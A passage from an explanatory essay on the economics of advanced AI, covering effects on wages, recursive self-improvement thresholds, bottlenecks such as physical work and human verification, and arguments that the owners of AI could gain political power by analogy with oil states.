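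Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as fast as Restrepo assumes. Performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but algorithms have limits too. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving is somewhat faster than the 40% annual price fall that Zhu found for language models. If people do remain cheaper for that long, both the gains and the losses from automation would arrive slowly.

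Jackson and Kanik find larger losses during the transition, because in their model people have to build the AI. They divide workers into three groups. The first includes translators and routine programmers, whom AI can replace, though some of these workers can also help build it. The second includes machine-learning engineers, who are needed to build AI and are also useful in other work. The third includes nurses and managers, who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

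As AI gets more productive, its price falls, and the wage of the first group, the replaceable workers, has to fall with it. The wage of the second group, the engineers, rises faster than output because AI developers compete with everyone else to hire them. In one case that Jackson and Kanik plot, the three groups start on the same wage, are the same size and are equally important to the rest of the economy, and the first two contribute equally to building AI. Their equations imply that by the time AI has replaced the first group everywhere except in AI development, output and the third group's wage have both risen by 10%. The engineers' wage has risen by 65%, while the replaceable workers' wage has fallen by 45%. The replaceable workers' wage rises with output from then on, but AI has to become another six times as productive before they are back where they started, and by then total output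 has doubled.

The winners could compensate the losers through taxes and still be better off, since output is higher. Retraining gives each translator who becomes an engineer the higher wage, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two wages during the transition. That ratio depends only on how productive AI is and what kinds of labour are needed to build it.

The main difference from Restrepo's model is whether AI development always needs people. If AI could also do the engineers' work, the engineers would lose their premium and join the replaceable group.

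### Machine thinking that makes more of itself

AI already does some of that engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Better models speed up the research that leads to further improvements.

Restrepo's model includes a milder version of this. When machines do science as well as production, output grows (1 + 1/*β*) times as fast as compute, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. Growth doesn't explode, because Restrepo assumes that AI doesn't speed up the growth of compute.

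Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. Automating all of the research would not be enough if each new idea were much harder to find than the last. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

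return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1

The first number is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Efficiency rises when it takes less compute to train a model of a given ability. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The third number, measured on Epoch AI's index of AI ability, is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, which would then triple efficiency again. Each point would therefore have to increase research effort by roughly 15%.

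The best available estimate of the gain per point is lower, at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after its models had gained about 16 points on the index. At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by 1.9 rather than 3. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

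Their threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They take the threefold figure from a 2024 study, but they also cite a later estimate of tenfold a year for all the methods used to build a model. That would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. An estimate of 2.5-fold, which covers only the first stage of training, would raise it to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet.

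*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, and below 1 when each leads to a smaller one. The measure can exceed 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the measure is below 1, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

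A self-sustaining loop might also do little for the rest of the economy. AI may get much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at running a hospital. The loop could stall for a similar reason. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, the total only falls by about half. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't yet improve.

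A second, slower loop is financial. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening inside AI companies. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if AI were no use in research, provided that better models raised income enough.

### Jobs and pay so far

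The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

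The 19% is a gap between groups, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean employment in the exposed ones had fallen by 11%. The finding also doesn't show what happened to the young people who weren't hired. Some may have found other work.

The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google attributed the pattern to interest rates. Higher rates make companies cautious about expanding, and the easiest way to save money is to stop hiring, which hurts young people most. The timing gives this explanation some support. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers found similar effects in the United States and Britain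 beginning in 2022. ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, and companies would have needed time to reorganise around it.

Interest rates explain the later data less well. The gap has widened steadily since August 2025, even though the effect of the 2022 and 2023 rate rises should have faded. The researchers also say they controlled for other economic shocks. AI therefore looks like a plausible cause of at least the recent widening, but the study compares occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The employment chart in the SIEPR brief also follows a fixed set of firms over five years, so it misses young people who went to work for new firms.

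There is less evidence on pay. The August 2025 version of the study found that companies had adjusted mainly through employment rather than wages. In the models of Restrepo and of Jackson and Kanik, everyone has a job and only the wage changes. But employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so the first losses may fall on people who never get hired, and average wages would not show these losses.

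The gains in output are also hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% fewer workers. These gains are far below the growth that Altman and Amodei expect, though it may be too early for that growth to show.

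*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by then and raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a point. The American rate often moves that much in a month.

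## The case that other things than thinking limit the economy

In Restrepo's model, output keeps growing with compute because machines eventually do all the work that could limit growth. Sceptics doubt that this will happen soon, if ever. A builder with access to unlimited thinking still needs bricks, a crane, planning permission and someone to inspect the wiring, and a better design can replace only some of these. How much cheap thinking adds to output depends on how easily it can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

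### A hundred times as much thinking

The elasticity measures how much firms switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical inputs such as materials, machines and manual work. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use 0.5% more thinking for each unit of physical input, so they spend a smaller share of their budget on it. If the elasticity is 2, they use 2% more and spend a larger share.

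The standard way to turn this into output is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

*Y* = (½ × *C*^*r* + ½ × *P*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is output, *C* is cognitive labour, *P* is the physical input and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *P*.

With one unit of each input, output is 1. If *C* rises to 100 while *P* stays at 1, and σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and 100^(−1) is 0.01. The average of 0.01 and 1 is 0.505, so output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities. It also shows incomes, assuming competition, so that each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output.

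| Case | Output | Thinking's share of income | Income from thinking | Income from the physical input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, any elasticity | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| Elasticity 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Elasticity 2 | 30.25 | 91% | 27.50 | 2.75 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thinking would only raise output to 2. Once thinking (*C*) has reached 100 units, another 100 units add half a per cent to output, while a second unit of the physical input nearly doubles it.

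At the low elasticity, the owners of thinking sell 100 times as much as before but earn 96% less, because the price of each unit has fallen about 2,500-fold. So owning something useful doesn't necessarily make people rich if it is abundant. Almost all the gain goes to the owners of the physical input, who might be electricians and nurses, but might also be the owners of land, mines and power stations.

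This result depends on competition among the owners. A single company that owned all the thinking would hold back supply to keep the price from collapsing. In this example, it would earn the most by selling one unit, as before, and the rest of the economy would gain nothing.

### Weak links

An actual economy has thousands of tasks rather than two inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty seal destroyed even though most of the shuttle worked. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

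Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With *s* and σ both at one half, this gives the ceiling of 2 from the example above. Software is about 2% of American output, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output. The 2% share is probably too low, because it comes from the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers who work for banks and hospitals.

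Jones and Tonetti also consider a much bigger case, in which machines become infinitely productive at everything a remote worker could do with a computer. They take this to be half of all the work people do, which accounts for a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

These results are sensitive to the elasticity, and most of the evidence that it is low comes from studies of capital and labour. One survey of those studies put the average at 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can respond to expensive labour by giving whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. But nobody has directly measured the elasticity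 between thinking and physical inputs, and capital and labour are each a mixture of the two.

The history of computers also offers some support for this case. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, as expected if the elasticity is below 1. But the data were published in 2024, so they largely miss the recent rush to build AI data centres.

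Weak links don't rule out fast growth, because machines can take those over too. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks machines had taken over, and they acknowledge that this was a "heroic measurement".

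They then simulate the future. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across the whole economy, growth speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income in that version becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model is no longer usable.

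Suppose people must always do 5% of the work, such as calming a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class. Infinitely productive machines for the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

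The same model can support quite different forecasts. With the updated figures in Jones's May 2026 talk, growth in the fast case reached 13% by 2040 rather than 10%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), written after its author heard Jones speak, predicts at least 30%, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. The two camps therefore disagree more about which tasks machines will be unable to do in 2040 than about the arithmetic.

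### Hands, buildings and experiments

The most obvious limits other than thinking are physical. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical one. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thought. They argue that an arm or an excavator's shovel does the physical work, and intelligence reduces the effort it wastes. Intelligence saturation is their term for the point where it wastes almost none, so more intelligence adds almost nothing.

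Their shorter article, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, illustrates this point with a baseball batter. A better brain predicts the ball's path more accurately, but some balls are out of reach and others are too fast for any human arm. The article also notes that manufacturing construction projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average. Chip factories are such projects, so even the supply of machine thinking depends partly on the slow physical sector. Machine thinking also needs electricity, and power stations have to supply the 300 megawatts that Colossus 1 uses.

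Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but over decades, a view they call "AI as Normal Technology". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July keynote, Narayanan points out that the hard part of developing a treatment is testing it, which often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Even if an AI system proposed a cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients who took it survived.

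This is a serious but not fatal problem for Amodei's hope of much faster progress in biology. Better thinking could help choose drugs that are more likely to work, so that fewer trials fail. It can't make a five-year survival study finish in one year unless researchers find an earlier measurement that reliably predicts survival. Narayanan thinks some tasks have firmer limits. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in today's measurements grow until no forecaster could precisely predict the weather on a given day next year.

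Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. Among the highest earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. Research productivity has fallen by 8% to 10% a year as the number of researchers has grown. Information technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. The evidence about earners is weak, because we can learn little from differences between clever people about what happens when a company can hire a million of them for the price of one. The research finding is more relevant, but it could mean that each new idea needs more thinking than the last, which is also a reason to want cheaper thinking.

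Their model sets the elasticity between the two sectors at 0.6, a figure taken from studies of manufacturing. It predicts that as AI takes over office work, the people who did it will move into physical jobs. Wages rise at first because better planning and design make a physical worker's hour more valuable, then fall as too many workers share the same tools and buildings. If AI capacity also doubles every six months, wages keep rising during the transition and then level off. Doubling the physical capital also helps, because the newcomers have more equipment to work with.

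In this model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, which makes the model unusually easy to test. Kording and Marinescu cite a study suggesting that firms using AI have grown faster than others, and that this growth has slightly reduced the share of workers in less exposed jobs, such as preparing and serving food. If so, by their theory, automation should have raised wages so far.

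### Who checks the work

Even in work that needs little physical labour or material, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit output. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it in a state that someone will take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging were only about a third of the job to begin with. If agents do that third instantly and the rest takes as long as before, a programmer can finish at most 1.5 times as much. Writing code 100 times faster already achieves nearly all of that gain, so writing it a million times faster would add very little.

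When AI does part of a job, the rest may take longer than before, because someone who didn't write a program, for example, has to study it before they can vouch for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats this checking as the central limit on the whole economy. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls with the price of compute, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. The first AI products to become popular produced pictures, chat and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds.

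In this account, the dangerous tasks are those that cost little to automate but a lot to verify. Suppose agents can write 200 safety reports a day and an engineer can properly check 20. The company can use only those 20, hire nine more engineers, or also send out the other 180, which nobody has read. Catalini and colleagues think competition will push many firms towards unchecked work, since the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output would then rise by more than useful output. The cost of checking, which made a cheap agent's finished work expensive, would then be a problem for the whole economy.

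They also worry about where future checkers will come from. People usually learn to judge a legal contract or a bridge design by doing years of routine work, and companies that automate that work stop hiring beginners. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers is what one would expect if this had begun, though its cause is disputed.

Trust also depends on how predictably a system fails. Narayanan's team tested whether models from three leading companies, released over about two years, behaved consistently, coped with small changes in their surroundings, recognised their own mistakes and failed in recoverable ways. Accuracy rose steeply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An employer can tolerate occasional errors from a capable system when they do little harm, but it can't let that system delete customer records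 unsupervised.

Rules in medicine, law and other professions add further delay by forbidding some productive uses of AI. Narayanan accepts that many of these rules exist for good reasons and thinks governments will have to change them gradually. Weak links give regulators another reason for caution. In a working paper with the same title as his talk, Jones notes that someone who wants to do harm only needs to break one link. AI that excels at software might take decades to deliver its gains, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system immediately.

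### Robots and automatic checks

One reply is that machines may also learn to do physical work and checking. A reader commenting on Kording and Marinescu's article argued that AI could design robots and the factories to build them, and that the robots could then multiply. In the CES example, *P* would then grow along with *C*. If both rise 100-fold, the bottleneck disappears and output rises 100-fold at any elasticity.

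Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what happens in between. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or folding a towel, tend to be hard for machines, while machines do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Bara adds to Restrepo's model an essential physical task that no amount of compute can do. He combines thinking and physical work with an elasticity of 1, so output is

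*Y* = *A* × *C*^(1−β) × *P*^β

Here β is the weight on physical work and *A* is the level of technology. As compute grows without limit, labour's share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero. If β is 0.5, the people who do the physical work receive half of all income, and their pay rises in proportion to output.

This result depends heavily on the elasticity being 1. Below 1, the same people would end up with nearly all the income, and above 1 with almost none. It also depends heavily on the assumption that machines can never do the task. Bara gives another example in which they can, but replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking. In that example, compute grows by 22% a year, and machines take over the thinking after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92, at which point labour's share drops to zero.

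The 92-year figure is mostly a result of the slow growth in compute. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the same equations would give about 2 years for thinking and 15 for physical work. Growth that fast may well not last for 15 years, and Bara describes his compute requirements as rough. Still, exponential growth would close a ten-million-fold gap sooner than its size suggests.

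A robot also needs a body, which Bara's equations leave out. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, according to figures that Kording and Marinescu cite. The price fell by about 5% a year, and the decline has been slowing. Even the lowest estimates of how fast AI prices are falling are higher than that. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a desert race in 2005 showed that they were possible. Robots may eventually remove the physical limit, but there is little sign so far that they are doing so at the speed of software.

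Automatic checking is much further along in some fields. A program can confirm every step of a formal mathematical proof, or test whether a piece of code gives the right answers, far faster than a person could. These checks are trustworthy because they don't work the way a language model does. Using one model to check another is riskier. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong and the checker misses one in ten of those errors at random. Then 1% of all jobs are wrong and get through. If half of the errors come from blind spots the checker shares, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5% of all jobs are wrong and get through. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of checking creates false confidence, because the second model's approval looks like an independent check.

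People can also check only a sample of the work. A light-bulb factory tests some of its bulbs until they fail, and an insurer could have its staff review one AI decision in fifty. Sampling shows how often mistakes happen, which is enough when each mistake is small, but it can't be relied on to catch a single rare error that could bring down a bridge. Human verification therefore looks like a lasting limit for work where one failure could do great damage or where nobody can say in advance what a good result is, and a much weaker limit elsewhere.

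### What AI-assisted work has produced so far

If bottlenecks matter, large gains on single tasks should shrink when researchers look at whole jobs and whole economies. Studies of AI assistants have found roughly this pattern. Kording and Marinescu list experiments and workplace studies, all of particular tasks or occupations, in which AI raised productivity by 15% to 56%, measured as time saved, tasks completed or output per hour.

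The wider studies give much smaller numbers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), whom Kording and Marinescu cite, used Danish administrative records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time and had no effect on employment. Bick and colleagues (2025) interviewed a representative sample of American adults in August and November 2024. Users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their time, which came to 1.4% across the workforce.

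Kording and Marinescu read these results as consistent with saturation, but slow adoption would produce the same pattern. The gap between 5.4% and 1.4% implies that AI users worked only about a quarter of the workforce's hours, so most of that gap is not evidence about bottlenecks. The drop from the task studies to 5.4% is more relevant because it compares people who all used AI, though the 5.4% figure includes many who used it only occasionally. The American interviews also predate agents that can work for hours on their own. At best, these studies show that the extra thinking supplied by AI had not yet had much effect by the end of 2024.

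In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and Jones says their pay is higher. Radiologists do more than read scans, and when scans become quicker to read, the rest of their work becomes more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

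### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Past technologies were slow to raise output even after they worked well. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts for the finding that steam power brought real productivity gains in Britain only after 1830, decades into the Industrial Revolution. The industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the economy much, and employers had to move workers into factories before the engines could raise productivity.

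Electricity is the closer comparison. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept everything else, and gained little. The advantage of electricity was that each machine could have its own motor and stand wherever it was most useful. Narayanan says it took 40 years to work this out, because it required new buildings, training and labour laws. He thinks companies that treat an AI agent as a drop-in replacement for an employee are repeating the owners' mistake, and he expects the reorganisation of office work to take decades.

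Some historical evidence counts against Narayanan's view. Kishtainy notes that information technology raised productivity much faster than steam had, and expects AI to raise it faster than earlier technologies did. An AI agent can use the computers and programs an office already has, whereas an electric motor was of little use in a building designed around a steam engine. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from old ones. Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, though he doubts that this would put everyone out of work.

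The speed of automation matters even if bottlenecks cap the gains. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) distinguishes a permanent rise in the growth rate from a one-off rise in the level of output, and shows that the one-off rise alone could be enormous. Spread over 40 years, the 3.6-fold gain from perfect machines that do 95% of all work would add about 3% a year to output, comparable to an unusually long boom. If firms needed only ten years, it would add nearly 14% a year, a faster rate than any large economy has sustained for a decade, and workers would have a quarter of the time to find other work.

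## The case that owners of AI will hold the power

Wages could become a small share of total income whether AI raises output by a fifth or a hundredfold. That need not make anyone poorer. In Restrepo's model, wages hold steady while the economy grows. But a wage also shows that somebody needs the worker, and people who expect AI's owners to hold the power think political influence depends on that need. If they are right, a population could live well but lose its political influence, and its comfort would then depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the AI.

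### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) set out this argument in full in *The Intelligence Curse*. They start with a company that can get a junior analyst's work from an AI system for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most companies would at first hire fewer graduates and leave junior posts empty after promotions, rather than sack existing staff. As AI systems improved, they would take over each higher layer of jobs in turn, until some firms needed only their top executives, and perhaps eventually not even them. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. They admit that the last stage is speculation, and that regulation, unions and inertia could slow the whole process.

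Money would buy more than it does now, because it would buy talent more reliably. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. Talented people are scarce, investors have trouble recognising them, and they often care more about their own projects than about a high salary. An AI that does research would have none of these drawbacks for a buyer. Anyone who could afford the chips could run a copy and put it to work on whatever they liked. Today a person with a good idea and no savings has something to offer a person with savings and no ideas, but the second person could manage alone with AI like this.

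Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in charge by voting, striking or rebelling. A government funded by workers' taxes gains from good schools and honest courts, since skilled people in a well-run country earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies did the work, the government could tax them instead, and it might raise more by building a power station than a primary school. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but they would need money to pay one.

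They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

Ordinary people's power to threaten those above them weakens too, because a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Drago and Laine draw an ancient parallel from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power then spread and inequality fell. McInnes and colleagues argue that states can't freely choose how to treat their people, because they have to keep up with other states. A country that spent heavily on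 people it no longer needed could fall behind one that spent the money on data centres.

In the last step, existing advantages become permanent. Today, outsiders can reach the top by founding a company, making a discovery or winning an argument. Drago and Laine think AI could eventually outdo people at all of these, with politics a likely exception because most voters probably want a human. They also don't expect much redistribution. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Even in their best case, where a rich and static society looks after everyone, people's positions would depend on family connections, such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

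This argument requires machines to do very nearly all the work, including that of soldiers and police. If people must always do some essential tasks, as in one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, workers could hold the power instead. For example, if nurses and electricians did the last 5% of the work and everything else depended on them, they could stop a far larger economy by striking than any union can today.

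The claim about governments is also too strong. Pensioners do little paid work and can't strike, yet democracies spend a lot on them, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine could answer that today's workers expect to be pensioners one day, and that a permanently jobless population would get less sympathy. Still, voting evidently gives people some power even if they don't work, at least while the government has to respect election results.

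In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) adds that AI companies could hold a kind of strike of their own by refusing a country access to systems its economy had come to rely on. OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor is a small commercial example. He also worries that people who expect machines to outdo them will stop learning difficult skills, which would make them easier to replace. He presents all this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

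### The comparison with oil states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its money from natural resources doesn't need to raise it by taxing its people, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine give the example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion and where nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This isn't a very good example, because minerals that nobody has mined bring in no money, and years of war would probably have kept the country poor anyway.

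Studies of many countries have reached conflicting conclusions about whether relying on oil makes a country less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakens demands for a say in government, and that it also pays for larger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared each country with its own past over a much longer period and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

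Haber and Menaldo's method allows for the real possibility that bad government causes dependence on oil, rather than the reverse, by keeping other industries from developing. But the long period they studied includes decades when foreign companies kept much of the oil profit. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) argued in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took control of the industry in the 1970s.

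Most countries will buy AI from foreign companies, so their governments would get little of the profit and would still need to collect taxes at home. They might be short of money, but they would still depend on their citizens in a way that an oil monarchy may not. The comparison with oil states fits best in countries where the AI companies are based, or where the state owns an AI company.

Governments that receive all of their country's oil money can still treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and throughout that period each was ruled by an autocrat who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote this comparison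 from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the fear of revolt would have the same effect on a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot plotters early and send drones against the rest.

Norway managed the same kind of windfall through its institutions. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, with little corruption and a critical press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. By this evidence, the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are, should have a better chance than the average oil state because it had elections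 and a varied economy long before it had AI, but there is much less reason for optimism about China.

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that the workers who mined and moved coal could cut off a country's energy by striking together, and that this helped them win the vote and the welfare state. Coal needed large numbers of miners, who worked underground with little supervision, and railwaymen and dockers to move it through a few narrow routes. Oil needs fewer workers, and they work on the surface where managers can watch them. It moves through pipelines and in tankers that can change course if one port is on strike.

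AI resembles oil in how few workers it needs. The economist Paul Krugman cites typical estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre for training AI, which costs about $8.2 billion to build, will employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. But a small workforce can have leverage if nobody else can do its job. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the shah. The people who maintain power lines and chip factories might have similar leverage until machines can do that work too.

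### Wages, profits and oligarchy

Whether or not AI can do people's jobs, Krugman thinks money for data centres comes at the expense of housing, factories and other investment that would have employed far more people. The US has about $700,000 of buildings and equipment per worker, so $8.2 billion spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman cites a forecast that the largest data-centre companies will spend over $10 trillion by 2032. He roughly estimates that this money will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere in the economy.

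He expects weaker demand for labour to slow wage growth, and possibly to lower wages after inflation, rather than to put ten million people out of work. The estimate assumes that every dollar spent on data centres comes out of other American investment. The loss is smaller if some of the money comes from abroad, or if its owners would otherwise have spent it on themselves. The estimate also leaves out what the data centres produce, which could make workers in other industries more valuable.

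In October 2026 Krugman connected this to the labour share, the part of income that goes to people for their work. The share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the share at the start of 2000 as 63.9%, and reports that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026. Hourly pay after inflation was 0.1% lower than a year before, according to the Bureau's first estimate.

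AI can't have caused most of this fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart showing that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so more than half of the drop since 2000 came long before ChatGPT. *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (Daily Sabah, 2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving overseas, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. The series also covers only businesses outside farming. It leaves out government, where most measured output is pay, so the share for the whole economy is higher.

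Krugman's larger point is that many Americans own a few shares through a pension while a small number own enormous fortunes, so the owners of capital are not one class. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. If $100 of wages became profit and went to households in proportion to the shares they own, the top 1% would get $54 and the poorer half would get $1. Krugman fears that a falling labour share will therefore speed up America's slide into oligarchy, in which a few very rich people dominate politics as well as business.

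### Fortunes that keep growing

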